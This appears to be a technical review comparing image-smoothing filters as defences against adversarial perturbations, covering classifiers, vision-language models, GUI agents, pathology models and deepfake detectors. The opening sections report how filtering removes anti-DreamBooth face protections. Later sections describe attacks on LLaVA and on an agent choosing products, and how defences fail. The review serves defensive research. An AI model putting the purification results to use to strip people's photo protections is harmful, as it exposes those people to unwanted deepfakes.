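*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed filter against four protections for faces. The protections target DreamBooth, which trains a diffusion model further on a few photographs of one person so that it can generate new pictures of them. One of them, Anti-DreamBooth, computes its perturbation against a stand-in for the model an abuser would train, and the other three build on the same idea.

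They applied the bilateral filter several times, then the guided filter, with the smoothed image as its input and the original perturbed photograph as its guide. This guide can bring back some of the perturbation near edges, as in the edge example above, but it can also restore facial detail that the bilateral filter blurred.

The table shows the similarity, measured by a face recognition model, between the real person and faces generated from a simple prompt for a photo of that person. Training on clean photographs gave a similarity of 0.69. DiffPure is a learned purifier that adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

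| Protection | No purification | Bilateral, then guided | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The two filters removed about half of Anti-DreamBooth's effect and apparently all of SimAC's and DisDiff's. HF-ADB, which concentrates its perturbation at high frequencies, had offered little protection even before filtering.

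Filtering restored the quality of the generated pictures less well than it restored identity. For Anti-DreamBooth, it raised a face-quality score from 0.10 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 for clean photographs. A score for overall image quality, where lower is better, hardly improved, going from 36.9 to 36.1, compared with 10.6 after DiffPure and 7.0 for clean photographs. The guide could have reintroduced the perturbation, which would explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

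All these numbers come from one person, with 30 generated images per prompt. Chen and colleagues say the trend was the same for other people, but give figures for the two filters only for this one. Two of the filtered results are slightly better than the result for clean photographs, probably by chance, so gaps of a few hundredths shouldn't count for much.

For a second prompt, which asked for a portrait taken with a professional camera, the filters raised Anti-DreamBooth's similarity score from 0.19 to 0.31, compared with 0.44 for clean photographs. However, the score covers only images in which software can detect a face. Without filtering, the software detected one in only 10% of the images, so the 0.19 is based on about three pictures. Filtering raised the detection rate to 70%, which is stronger evidence here than the change in similarity.

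Chen and colleagues did not test the two filters separately, so the bilateral filter may have produced most of the effect, and the guided filter may have helped or harmed the result. They also did not train on clean photographs passed through the filters, which would have shown how much the filtering itself reduces performance.

### Adverse Cleaner

Adverse Cleaner, a free tool that Lvmin Zhang released in 2023, uses the same pair of filters. Researchers now often test their new protections against it.

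Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, designed two protections, DIA-PT and DIA-R, against a common way of editing photographs. The editor converts a photograph back into the noise from which a diffusion model could have generated it, then generates it again with a changed description. Both protections perturb the photograph so that this conversion goes wrong. One measure, in decibels, is how well the edited picture preserves the parts that should stay the same. A higher value means that the protection worked less well.

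| 700 test images | No purification | Adverse Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-PT | 18.8 dB | 21.9 dB |
| DIA-R | 18.8 dB | 20.6 dB |

Unprotected photographs scored 23.8 dB, so Adverse Cleaner undid about 62% of the damage from DIA-PT and 36% from DIA-R. Measured by how well the edited picture matched the new description, it undid 84% and 51%. Hong and colleagues say that common purification methods, including this one, weakened their protections only slightly. That seems to understate the filter's effect, particularly on DIA-PT. Adding noise and then enlarging the image with a diffusion model undid more of the damage from both, reaching 22.8 and 22.9 dB.

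In *I2V-DETACH*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Adverse Cleaner on protections against models that turn a photograph into a video. Using 100 images, they measured how closely the video frames resembled the original photograph, with lower scores meaning stronger protection. Unprotected images scored 89.2. They do not name the video model for the filtered test, but the scores are consistent with CogVideoX, which they used for most of their experiments. The unfiltered scores below are for that model.

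| Protection | No purification | Adverse Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| EditShield | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| I2VGuard | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Anti-I2V | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| AdvPaint | 78.4 | 85.7 |
| I2V-DETACH | 65.5 | 73.6 |
| I2V-DETACH, with frequency-based perturbations | 63.3 | 70.5 |

Adverse Cleaner undid about two thirds of AdvPaint's effect and a third of I2V-DETACH's, but almost none of I2VGuard's. Videos made from images protected by EditShield resembled the originals slightly less after filtering than before. The filters may have caused this by removing detail from the photographs. Lee and colleagues did not filter unprotected images, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from lost detail and how much from what remained of the perturbation.

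Bilateral and guided filtering did better in Chen and colleagues' study than Adverse Cleaner did in these two, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The results may also differ because Chen and colleagues wanted to show that protections fail, while the other two groups were presenting their own protections and had little reason to look for the filter settings that would work best against them.

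### The missing tests on classifiers

Few published studies, if any, seem to have tested the guided filter alone in front of an image classifier. Studies of classifiers have instead used the filters described in earlier sections. Ratzlaff and Li chose the bilateral filter and hoped to explore better filters later.

The bilateral filter results are the closest substitute, but they may not apply to the guided filter. Both filters smooth flat areas, but the guided filter leaves much more of a perturbation beside strong edges. Smaller windows would narrow the strips along edges where this happens, though they would also smooth flat areas less.

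The tests on generators don't fill the gap either. Removing half of a protective perturbation may make the generated face look somewhat more like the real person, but removing half of a PGD perturbation may not restore a classifier's first choice, because PGD usually pushes an image well past the point where the label flips. A simple experiment could settle the question by running the self-guided filter and the bilateral filter on the same attacked ImageNet photographs, over a range of settings, and comparing the two filters on both clean and robust accuracy.

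## Spectral and guided filters compared

Direct tests are lacking, so a worked example best shows how a guided filter differs from a spectral one. A row of pixels steps from 100 to 180, as it would at the edge of a dark object against a lighter wall. An attacker adds the alternating perturbation of +8 and −8 used earlier.

### A step with a perturbation on it

The spectral filter here is the ¼, ½, ¼ blur, which removes this alternation both at the step and in flat regions. It also blurs a clean step, turning 100, 100, 180, 180 into 100, 120, 160, 180.

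The guided filter in this example uses the row as its own guide, with windows of 8 pixels and λ = 650. On flat ground, all the variance in a window comes from the perturbation and equals 8² = 64. The share of the perturbation that passes is

$$\frac{64}{64+650}=\frac{64}{714}\approx 9\%$$

In a window centred on the step, half the pixels lie 40 levels below the average and half lie 40 above it. This adds 40² = 1,600 to the variance, and the share becomes

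$$\frac{1664}{1664+650}=\frac{1664}{2314}\approx 72\%$$

A pixel right beside the step belongs to eight windows, only one of which is centred on the step. The share averages about 60% over all eight. The output at that pixel differs from the filtered clean row by 5 to 6 levels, depending on whether the perturbation raises or lowers the pixel.

The guided filter also changes the step. With these settings, the four clean pixels around it become 109, 113, 167, 171. The jump in the middle is 54 levels, compared with 40 after the blur, so the edge stays sharper. But the guided filter changes seven pixels on each side, by amounts that shrink with distance from the step, while the blur changes only one. This fringe is called a halo, and *Gradient Domain Weighted Guided Image Filtering* (2022) describes it as a common problem with the filter. A smaller λ reduces the halo but lets more of the perturbation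 through. With λ = 100, 39% of the alternation remains in flat regions.

### Slower perturbations

When the perturbation changes more slowly, with four pixels at +8 followed by four at −8, the small blur reduces it from 8 levels to 4 at the pixels next to each sign change and leaves the other half of the pixels unchanged. The guided filter still passes only 9% of the perturbation in flat areas of the image, because every 8-pixel window holds exactly one full cycle, with an average of zero and a variance of 64.

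The wider window explains this result. A plain average over 8 pixels would remove both the slow and fast patterns completely, but it would also turn the step into a ramp with seven values between 100 and 180. The guided filter's advantage is that it can average over a wide window and still keep much of the step.

| Filter | Fast pattern, flat ground | Fast pattern, beside the step | Slow pattern, flat ground | Clean step |
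|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur of ¼, ½, ¼ | 0% | 0% | 79% | 100, 120, 160, 180 |
| Average over 8 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | Ramp through 110, 120, … 170 |
| Self-guided, λ = 650 | 9% | About 60% | 9% | 109, 113, 167, 171 |

Each percentage is the share of the perturbation that survives. For the blur and the slow pattern, this share is the root mean square over all the pixels.

A perturbation that varies even more slowly across the image mostly passes through all three filters. If it is a smooth wave that repeats every 32 pixels, the guided filter passes about 80% of it in flat regions, the 8-pixel average passes 90% and the small blur passes 99%.

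*BlurGuard* (2025) relies on this weakness to protect photographs against AI editing. Its perturbations contain very little high-frequency content and withstood each of seven purification methods, including JPEG compression. The same methods readily defeated all the older protections in the test. Purification sometimes made BlurGuard's protection more effective. These tests used image generators, so they don't show how well a low-frequency perturbation would fool a classifier.

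### Selecting by frequency or by variance

A spectral filter treats each frequency the same way across the whole image, so it damages edges. A guided filter instead smooths each area according to its local variance, whether that variance comes from the picture or from the attacker. It therefore leaves perturbations in place at edges and in texture.

Texture is probably the bigger problem for the guided filter because it can cover much of a photograph. In a texture with a standard deviation of 20 levels, such as gravel or coarse cloth, the filter in the example passes about 42% of the perturbation over the whole textured area.

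A low-pass filter removes the same fraction of a perturbation whatever its size, although JPEG is an exception because it rounds. A guided filter removes a smaller fraction of a stronger perturbation, because the perturbation raises the local variance and the filter then smooths less. In the example, the share that passes in flat regions grows from 9% at 8 levels to 28% at 16 and 61% at 32, so a perturbation four times as strong leaves about 27 times as much behind.

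The guided filter is roughly a low-pass filter whose strength varies across the image. If the local variance is the same everywhere, it is a spectral filter that keeps the low frequencies and weakens all the high ones by the same factor. Near edges, it weakens the high frequencies much less.

| | Spectral filter | Guided filter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Cutoff or kernel width; for JPEG, the quality setting | Window size, λ and the guidance image |
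| Cost for N pixels | About N log N with a Fourier transform; proportional to N for JPEG or a small kernel | Proportional to N, whatever the window size |
| Typical damage to the picture | Soft edges, ripples or block artefacts | Halos at edges, flattened faint texture |
| Perturbations it tends to miss | Those inside the pass band | Those at edges or in texture, and slow or strong ones |

A filter that works against an attack can still be unusable if it damages the image too much. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports that a low-pass filter restored accuracy on attacked microscope images but blurred them to a clinically unacceptable degree.

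Speed seldom determines which filter is chosen. In *Shield* (2018), JPEG took at most 107 seconds to compress 50,000 images at quality 80, or about 2 milliseconds each. A median filter took at least 14 times as long, though the difference may be due as much to the software as to the method.

Even the bilateral filter takes little compute compared with a large network if its windows are small. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026), calculate that ten passes of the filter over a CIFAR-10 image take 3.6 million operations. The smallest of the large networks they tested takes 1.7 billion to classify the same image.

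The guided filter's speed matters more for large photographs. He and Sun note that users normally enlarge the window in proportion to the image. By Stalder and colleagues' formula, a 17 × 17 bilateral window takes over 9,000 operations per pixel, 32 times as many as a 3 × 3 window. The guided filter takes the same number of operations per pixel whatever the window size.

### Seven smoothing filters on ImageNet

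The example can't show which filter restores more labels in practice. Tang and colleagues compared seven smoothing filters in 2019, but not the guided filter. They took the 39,156 ImageNet validation images that a ResNet-152 classified correctly and attacked them with 20-step PGD that did not account for any filter. The attack budgets were 0.01 and 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 and 12.8 levels.

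Three of the filters were the simple mean, Gaussian and median filters. Two were the edge-preserving filters described earlier, anisotropic diffusion and the bilateral filter. The others were non-local means and modified curvature motion, which treats a colour image as a surface and gradually smooths it.

As Tang and colleagues made the filters stronger, accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. This is expected, because a stronger filter removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

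The four best methods were diffusion, curvature motion, the bilateral filter and the plain mean filter, so preserving edges brought no reliable advantage. The other three, including the Gaussian filter, scored 20 to 30% lower. The gap between the mean and Gaussian filters is suspicious, because at similar widths they do nearly the same thing to an image. Tang and colleagues tuned the parameters one at a time, so they may have missed a good setting for the Gaussian filter.

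The PGD images were saved as JPEG files before filtering, so every filter worked on perturbations that had already survived some compression. This could have hidden part of the benefit of filters that remove the same frequencies as JPEG.

The best filter strength varied widely between images. For anisotropic diffusion, Tang and colleagues tried up to 30 passes on each image and counted a success if the label was correct after any of them.

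| PGD budget | Same number of passes for all images | Best number for each image, chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | 55.5% | 70.1% |

No defender could reach the figures on the right this way, because choosing the strength requires knowing the correct label. Luck also raises these figures, since each image gets up to 30 chances to be classified correctly. Even so, 16% of the images at the smaller budget and 30% at the larger one were misclassified at every strength.

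Accuracy also varied between classes, from below 20% to almost 100% for diffusion against the weaker attack, so a test on a few classes can give a misleading ranking. For each of the diffusion, bilateral and mean filters, Tang and colleagues could pick a subset of more than 10,000 images on which that filter scored 100% and its rivals about 88 to 94%. They therefore did not declare a winner.

In these subsets, the mean filter scored higher than each edge-preserving filter on the images picked to favour the other one. On the images picked to favour diffusion, the mean filter scored 93.8% and the bilateral filter 88.5%. On those picked to favour the bilateral filter, the mean filter scored 93.8% and diffusion 92.8%. This is only weak evidence for plain filters, because all the subsets favour images that the network classified confidently after filtering.

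More surprisingly, with the filters fixed, accuracy fell as PGD took more steps but then recovered as the number rose towards 100. Without a filter, accuracy also fell, but it stayed low. Perhaps the longer attacks fitted the perturbation so closely to the unfiltered network that filtering disrupted the perturbation more easily. Part of the curve is hard to interpret, however, because Tang and colleagues switched to a subset of 5,000 images at 50 steps.

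Any conclusion about the guided filter from these results is an inference. A guided filter with a very large λ is a mean filter applied twice, and the mean filter was among the best four. If a defender tuned λ and the window size on the test images, as Tang and colleagues tuned their filters, the guided filter should therefore do about as well as the mean filter or better. It is unclear whether keeping the edges would help, and the bilateral and diffusion results give little reason to expect a large gain.

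### A newer comparison on a vision-language model

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison. It tested defences for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, against the version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The attack did not take the defences into account.

Frequency compression is a spectral defence. Another defence picks one of three edge-preserving filters at random for each image: the bilateral filter, the self-guided filter, or an average over neighbours whose values lie within a fixed distance of the centre pixel's. Chen, Ouyang and Wu designed this filtering step as half of a larger defence but also tested it alone.

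They also included total variation minimisation, which finds an image close to the input while keeping the total difference between neighbouring pixels as small as possible. It smooths flat areas and tends to keep strong edges, so it too is edge-preserving.

The table gives scores without an attack and under an attack with a budget of 4/255. For COCO and Flickr30k, the score measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. For the other two, the score is the percentage of correct answers. The questions in TextVQA are about text in photographs.

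| Test | No defence | Frequency compression | Random edge-preserving filter | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 115.1 | 115.4 | 114.8 | 114.5 |
| COCO, attacked | 15.0 | 91.8 | 65.3 | 81.7 |
| Flickr30k, clean | 82.5 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Flickr30k, attacked | 8.4 | 57.0 | 37.8 | 46.3 |
| VQAv2, clean | 76.4 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| VQAv2, attacked | 30.3 | 64.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 |
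| TextVQA, clean | 48.6 | 35.7 | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| TextVQA, attacked | 10.9 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 |

Frequency compression did best under attack on three of the four tests. On the fourth, TextVQA, it had no advantage under attack and lowered the score on clean images by 12.9 points, compared with 0.7 for the random edge-preserving filter. The step example would suggest this result, because letters consist of thin strokes with sharp edges, which a spectral filter blurs and an edge-preserving filter can keep. Captioning a picture of a dog on a sofa doesn't depend on such detail.

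The results provide little evidence about the guided filter on its own, since it processed only about a third of the images. Chen, Ouyang and Wu also varied the strength of individual filters. Stronger smoothing generally helped under attack, but it reduced clean accuracy more on TextVQA than on COCO. As they raised the threshold for the filter that averages similar neighbours, its benefit levelled off on COCO and shrank on TextVQA. Tang and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall.

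Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether such scores measure how well a filter removes the perturbation. When they replaced the smoothing with a random shift, rotation or change of scale, the COCO score under attack was 94.0, higher than for any filter in the table. Shifting an image by a few pixels, with those that leave one side wrapping around to the other, removes none of the perturbation, yet it weakened the attack substantially.

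A shift of 14 pixels helped much less. LLaVA cuts an image into patches 14 pixels wide, so each patch still contains the same pixels after that shift. The attack seems to depend on how the perturbation lines up with the patches. A filter could therefore score well by disturbing the image in a way the attack wasn't designed to withstand, so frequency compression's lead doesn't prove that it removed more of the perturbation.

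Larger budgets separated the two kinds of defence more clearly. The table gives COCO scores under attack.

| Budget | No defence | Frequency compression | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 15.0 | 91.8 | 81.7 |
| 16/255 | 2.7 | 73.1 | 41.6 |
| 32/255 | 1.7 | 57.9 | 2.7 |

At a perturbation budget of 32/255, total variation minimisation was hardly better than no defence, while frequency compression kept about half of the clean score. The guided filter would probably also fail at this budget unless λ were much larger, because a perturbation of 32 levels has as much variance as a step of 64 levels. Chen, Ouyang and Wu used recommended settings for the competing defences. A stronger setting might have made total variation minimisation effective while degrading clean images somewhat.

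### Comparing filters at equal cost

A filter that smooths more will often look better under attack, so a comparison is fair only if the filters do similar damage to clean images. The settings in *SmoothShift* were clearly unequal in this respect on TextVQA. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, avoid this by setting a limit on how much clean accuracy a defence may lose, then choosing the strongest setting of each rival within that limit. They also check the main findings on separate images.

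In one test, a model had to choose a product on a shopping page while an attacker perturbed the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% of the choices correct under attack but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. When the permitted loss was 3.0 points, the best of the simple methods (JPEG, rounding the pixel values and adding random noise) kept only 40.0% correct. The test did not include an edge-preserving filter, but the same procedure would work for one.

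Stalder and colleagues happen to come close to an equal-cost comparison. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a filter as its first layer and attacked the resulting system. One version used ten passes of a bilateral filter and another used JPEG at quality 25.

| | No filter | Bilateral | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.3% | 46.9% |
| PGD, about 8/255 per pixel | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
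| PGD, L2 budget of 0.51 | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.7% |

The bilateral filter was much better against random noise, but under the per-pixel attack almost no accuracy remained with either filter. The L2 attack was the only one of the two in which the bilateral filter's lead exceeded the variation between training runs. Its L2 budget of 0.51 allows an average change of about 2.3 levels per pixel value. The result fits the idea that filters which depend on local contrast work best against weak perturbations, but two attacks are too few to establish this.

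How well a filter works can depend as much on the perturbation's shape as on its strength. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) attacked ImageNet photographs by drawing three thin, brightly coloured curves that changed at most 133 pixels each. A 3 × 3 median filter restored the original label in 77.1% of cases, while JPEG compression did so in 41.4% at its best quality setting.

This success would probably not carry over to the guided filter, even though both it and the median filter preserve edges. A line one pixel wide and 135 levels brighter than its surroundings fills an eighth of an 8 × 8 window and gives the window a variance of about 1,990. With λ = 650, the guided filter would keep three quarters of the line's contrast, as it would for a real edge.

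## Damage to clean images and filtering only when needed

A filter in front of a model processes every image, and in most systems nearly all of them are clean. A small loss of clean accuracy can therefore cause more errors than the filter prevents. Suppose a filter corrects 80% of attacked images but lowers clean accuracy by one point. If fewer than about 1 in 80 images is attacked, the filter adds errors overall. An operator may still accept this if the errors an attacker chooses are much more harmful.

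### Lost detail and unfamiliar images

Filters lower accuracy on clean images by removing detail that the model uses and by producing images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining on filtered images can reduce the second problem, but it can't restore the lost detail. For example, if two bird species differ only in fine plumage and the filter turns both the same smooth grey, no network can tell them apart afterwards.

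A Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies without completely removing them, so in exact arithmetic a network could amplify them again. Rounding usually prevents this. For example, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel shrinks a pattern that alternates by ±30 brightness levels to about ±0.4, and rounding to whole levels then removes it.

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, nearly separated the two losses. They blurred ImageNet photographs by averaging over a disc, as an out-of-focus lens would, and tested the convolutional network VGG-16 before and after a short retraining. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The training mixture contained sharp images and images blurred with discs of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels.

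| Test images | Original network | Retrained on the mixture | Retrained on radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Disc, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.4% | 67.0% |
| Disc, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% |

The strongest blur lowered the original network's accuracy by 29.9 points, and retraining on that blur alone recovered 27.5 of them, so most of the damage came from the network's unfamiliarity with blurred images. The 16.1% result on sharp photographs supports the same conclusion, because sharp photographs contain all the information in the blurred ones. The remaining loss of about 2.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of lost detail, which would probably be larger if only the network's first guess counted.

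Retraining also has to match the filter. The mixture contained no motion blur, and accuracy on motion-blurred images fell slightly. A defender who changes the filter may have to retrain again.

Small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, have less detail to lose. The bilateral filter lowered the clean accuracy of Stalder and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 5.5 points, even though the network was trained on filtered images. Adding random noise to the filter lowered clean accuracy further.

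### Gaussian filtering with retrained networks

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, based a defence on retraining with half of the training images unchanged and the other half blurred by random amounts. At test time, they added an FGSM perturbation computed without the filter and then applied a Gaussian blur.

The experiments used a small convolutional network with about 915,000 parameters and the much larger EfficientNetB3. The data included CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Natural Images (6,899 photographs in eight easy classes) and 2,188 pictures of rock-paper-scissors hand gestures. The table shows some of the results, with the budget as a percentage of the brightness range.

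| Network and data | Budget | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Natural Images | 5% | 20.6% | 91.3% |
| Small network, Natural Images | 20% | 18.8% | 89.4% |
| Small network, hand gestures | 5% | 73.8% | 94.7% |
| Small network, hand gestures | 20% | 57.6% | 73.8% |
| EfficientNetB3, Natural Images | 5% | 97.7% | 100% |
| EfficientNetB3, Natural Images | 20% | 25.0% | 88.1% |
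| EfficientNetB3, ImageNet | 15% | 69.9% | 78.1% |
| EfficientNetB3, ImageNet | 20% | 48.1% | 72.0% |

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok describe the loss on clean images as slight, but they plot clean accuracy without giving figures.

The accuracy figures for attacked images are inflated because the attack was weak. Its budget of 15% is about 38 brightness levels, nearly five times the usual 8, yet EfficientNetB3 classified 69.9% of the ImageNet photographs correctly without a filter. A competent iterative attack with that budget would have reduced accuracy to almost zero. The filter size was also chosen to give the highest accuracy on attacked images.

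The reported average is an 8.8-fold reduction in errors. About half of that comes from one case, in which errors fell from 18.6% to 0.4%. Without that case, the average reduction is about 4.7-fold.

Retraining didn't always help under attack, either. On the hand gestures, it helped with perturbations below about 3% of the brightness range, but with stronger ones, the filter improved the original network more than the retrained one.

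### The cost for models that nobody retrains

Many systems use a large pretrained model without retraining it, so they lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for DINOv2, a vision transformer whose output is the starting point for many tasks. The figures below are for clean images. The segmentation score is the mean intersection over union, as it was for the street scenes earlier, and the retrieval score measures how well the model finds photographs of the same building.

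| Task | No filter | Gaussian blur | Wiener filter | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 94.9 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| Segmentation | 79.3 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Retrieval | 84.5 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 84.6 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The blur reduced performance on clean images twice as much in segmentation as in classification, probably because segmentation requires locating object outlines exactly. The filters that did the most damage to clean images also gave the most protection. Under filter-unaware PGD at 3/255, classification accuracy was 88.6% with the blur, 74.3% with the Wiener filter and 52.7% with JPEG.

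Dithering did better than this trade-off would suggest. It rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over its neighbours. With four levels per colour channel, it scored 93.3% on clean images and 84.8% under the same attack.

Belousov and colleagues also applied the blur to images given to PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.9% to 91.0% for yes-or-no questions, but from 72.7% to 56.9% for questions with numerical answers. A defender who tested only classification would miss a loss of this size.

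The damage can also differ between models that do the same job. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. JPEG at quality 75 lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 79.3%, but UGround's only from 88.3% to 87.5%. JPEG removes the same detail for both models, and UGround's accuracy evidently depends little on that detail. Much of OS-Atlas's loss therefore probably occurs because compressed images differ from those it was trained on, and retraining could reduce it.

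### Microscope images

In medicine, a diagnosis may depend on the lost detail. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a single noise pattern that works on almost any tissue image. They computed it against one model, UNI2-h, in about 13 minutes from 900 images, with changes limited to 20 brightness levels. The pattern moves the model's internal description of each image as far as possible from that of the clean version.

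The task was to sort images of colorectal tissue into nine types. The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%. It also worked on models not used to design it, reducing accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-Gigapath. Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect.

A low-pass filter largely restored accuracy but degraded the images more than is clinically acceptable. Wang and colleagues express this loss of quality as a lower numerical aperture, which measures how fine a detail a microscope lens can resolve. Their three filters lowered the effective aperture to about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025.

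These apertures keep only waves with at most 25, 10 or 5 cycles across the image, out of a possible 112. Each image is 112 micrometres wide, so the finest remaining pattern repeats about every 4.5, 11 or 22 micrometres, compared with every 1 micrometre in the original. A cell nucleus is typically 5 to 10 micrometres across. The mildest filter would reduce it to a blob without internal structure, and the strongest would blur whole cells together.

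This objection is based on optics rather than a trial with pathologists. A hospital could show the pathologist the original image and filter only the copy that goes to the model. Filtering that copy seems workable for recognising tissue types, which depends partly on coarse structure, but much less workable for judgements that depend on the inside of a nucleus.

The filter also failed against an attacker who expected it. Wang and colleagues computed a second pattern that took the filter into account. With the filter in place, this pattern severely reduced UNI2-h's accuracy and substantially reduced that of the other six models tested. A hospital that filtered every image would lose image detail and still be open to this attack.

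They suggest detecting attacked images instead. A small network trained to recognise the perturbations caught 99.7% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. The laboratory would then rescan the glass slide for each flagged image. If it filtered only the flagged images instead, clean accuracy could fall by at most 1.3 points, however destructive the filter, because the other clean images would reach the model unchanged.

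### Feature squeezing

A filter can also be used to detect adversarial images. The system classifies each image before and after filtering and flags it if the two results differ greatly, whether or not the filtered result is correct.

Xu and colleagues call this feature squeezing. The model's output p(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each class, and the score adds up the changes in all of them:

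$$s(x)=\sum_{c}\left|p_c(x)-p_c(g(x))\right|$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the model rates an image 90% cat and 10% dog, and the filtered version 20% cat and 80% dog, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several filters, the system uses the largest score.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of those in a training set exceeded it. This requires no knowledge of the attack. They combined rounding of the pixel values with a 2 × 2 median filter and, for colour images, non-local means.

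| Data | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Xu and colleagues also chose the filter combination that did best against these same attacks, so the detection rates are somewhat too high.

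The median filter accounted for most of the detection on colour images. Used alone on CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 version caught 83.6% of the successful attacks, but the 3 × 3 version caught only 48.6%. The larger window changes the classification of clean images so often that the detection threshold has to rise from 1.13 to 1.94, almost the maximum score. Damage to clean images therefore weakens detection too, even if no filtered image is used for the final answer.

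Detection also varied by attack. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 55% of the repeated FGSM examples and 21% of the FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that the FGSM perturbations were too large for their filters. If the model gives the same wrong answer before and after filtering, the score is low and the image passes as clean.

False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images carry an attack. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the detector would flag about 85 of those 100 and more than 4,900 clean images. A stricter threshold that flagged 1.3% of clean images caught only 62% of the successful attacks.

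Flagged images need a response other than the same filter. The clean images that the detector flags are mostly those whose label the filter changes, so filtering only the flagged images would do nearly as much damage as filtering every image. Xu and colleagues reject flagged images instead. A system could also request a new photograph or pass the image to a person.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) soon showed that stronger attacks evade feature squeezing. The method is still a common point of comparison, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a version with a 2 × 2 median filter that may flag 20% of clean training images.

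In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested filters on EfficientNetB0, a network for small devices. After JPEG compression at quality 90, its accuracy was 91% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. After a 5 × 5 median filter, its accuracy was 55% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. They conclude that filtering changes the network's output much more for clean images than for attacked ones, and propose using this difference to detect attacks.

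An error in processing the images seems a more likely explanation. The budget was about an eighth of one brightness level, so the clean and attacked images should have been almost identical after JPEG compression. But by the paper's own measure of image quality, they differed by more than half the brightness range, whatever the budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this difference to the network's internal scaling. If the attacked images reached the network on the wrong brightness scale, its output would have been wrong with or without a filter.

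### A median test for deepfake detectors

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tested filtering as a way to detect attacks on models that distinguish real photographs from fakes. An attacker can perturb a fake so that such a model accepts it as real. Kim and colleagues applied a 3 × 3 median filter and recorded how far the model's score moved towards "fake".

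They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. They compared attacked images with clean fakes and with real photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 80, using 100 images of each kind.

| Model under test | Attack on SigLIP+DINOv2, against clean fakes | Same attack, against JPEG photographs | Attack on ForAda, against clean fakes | Same attack, against JPEG photographs |
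|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP+DINOv2 | 0.997 | 0.834 | 0.872 | 0.225 |
| ForAda | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.642 | 0.554 |
| GenD-DINOv3 | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.481 | 0.496 |
| EFFORT | 0.088 | 0.701 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

The test worked almost perfectly on SigLIP+DINOv2 when that model was the target, but poorly on ForAda even for attacks aimed at ForAda. Ordinary JPEG compression also caused a response to the filter similar to that caused by an attack. When Kim and colleagues combined SigLIP+DINOv2 with GenD-DINOv3, the two models they had entered in a competition, the test's AUROC for separating attacked images from JPEG photographs was 0.530, close to chance.

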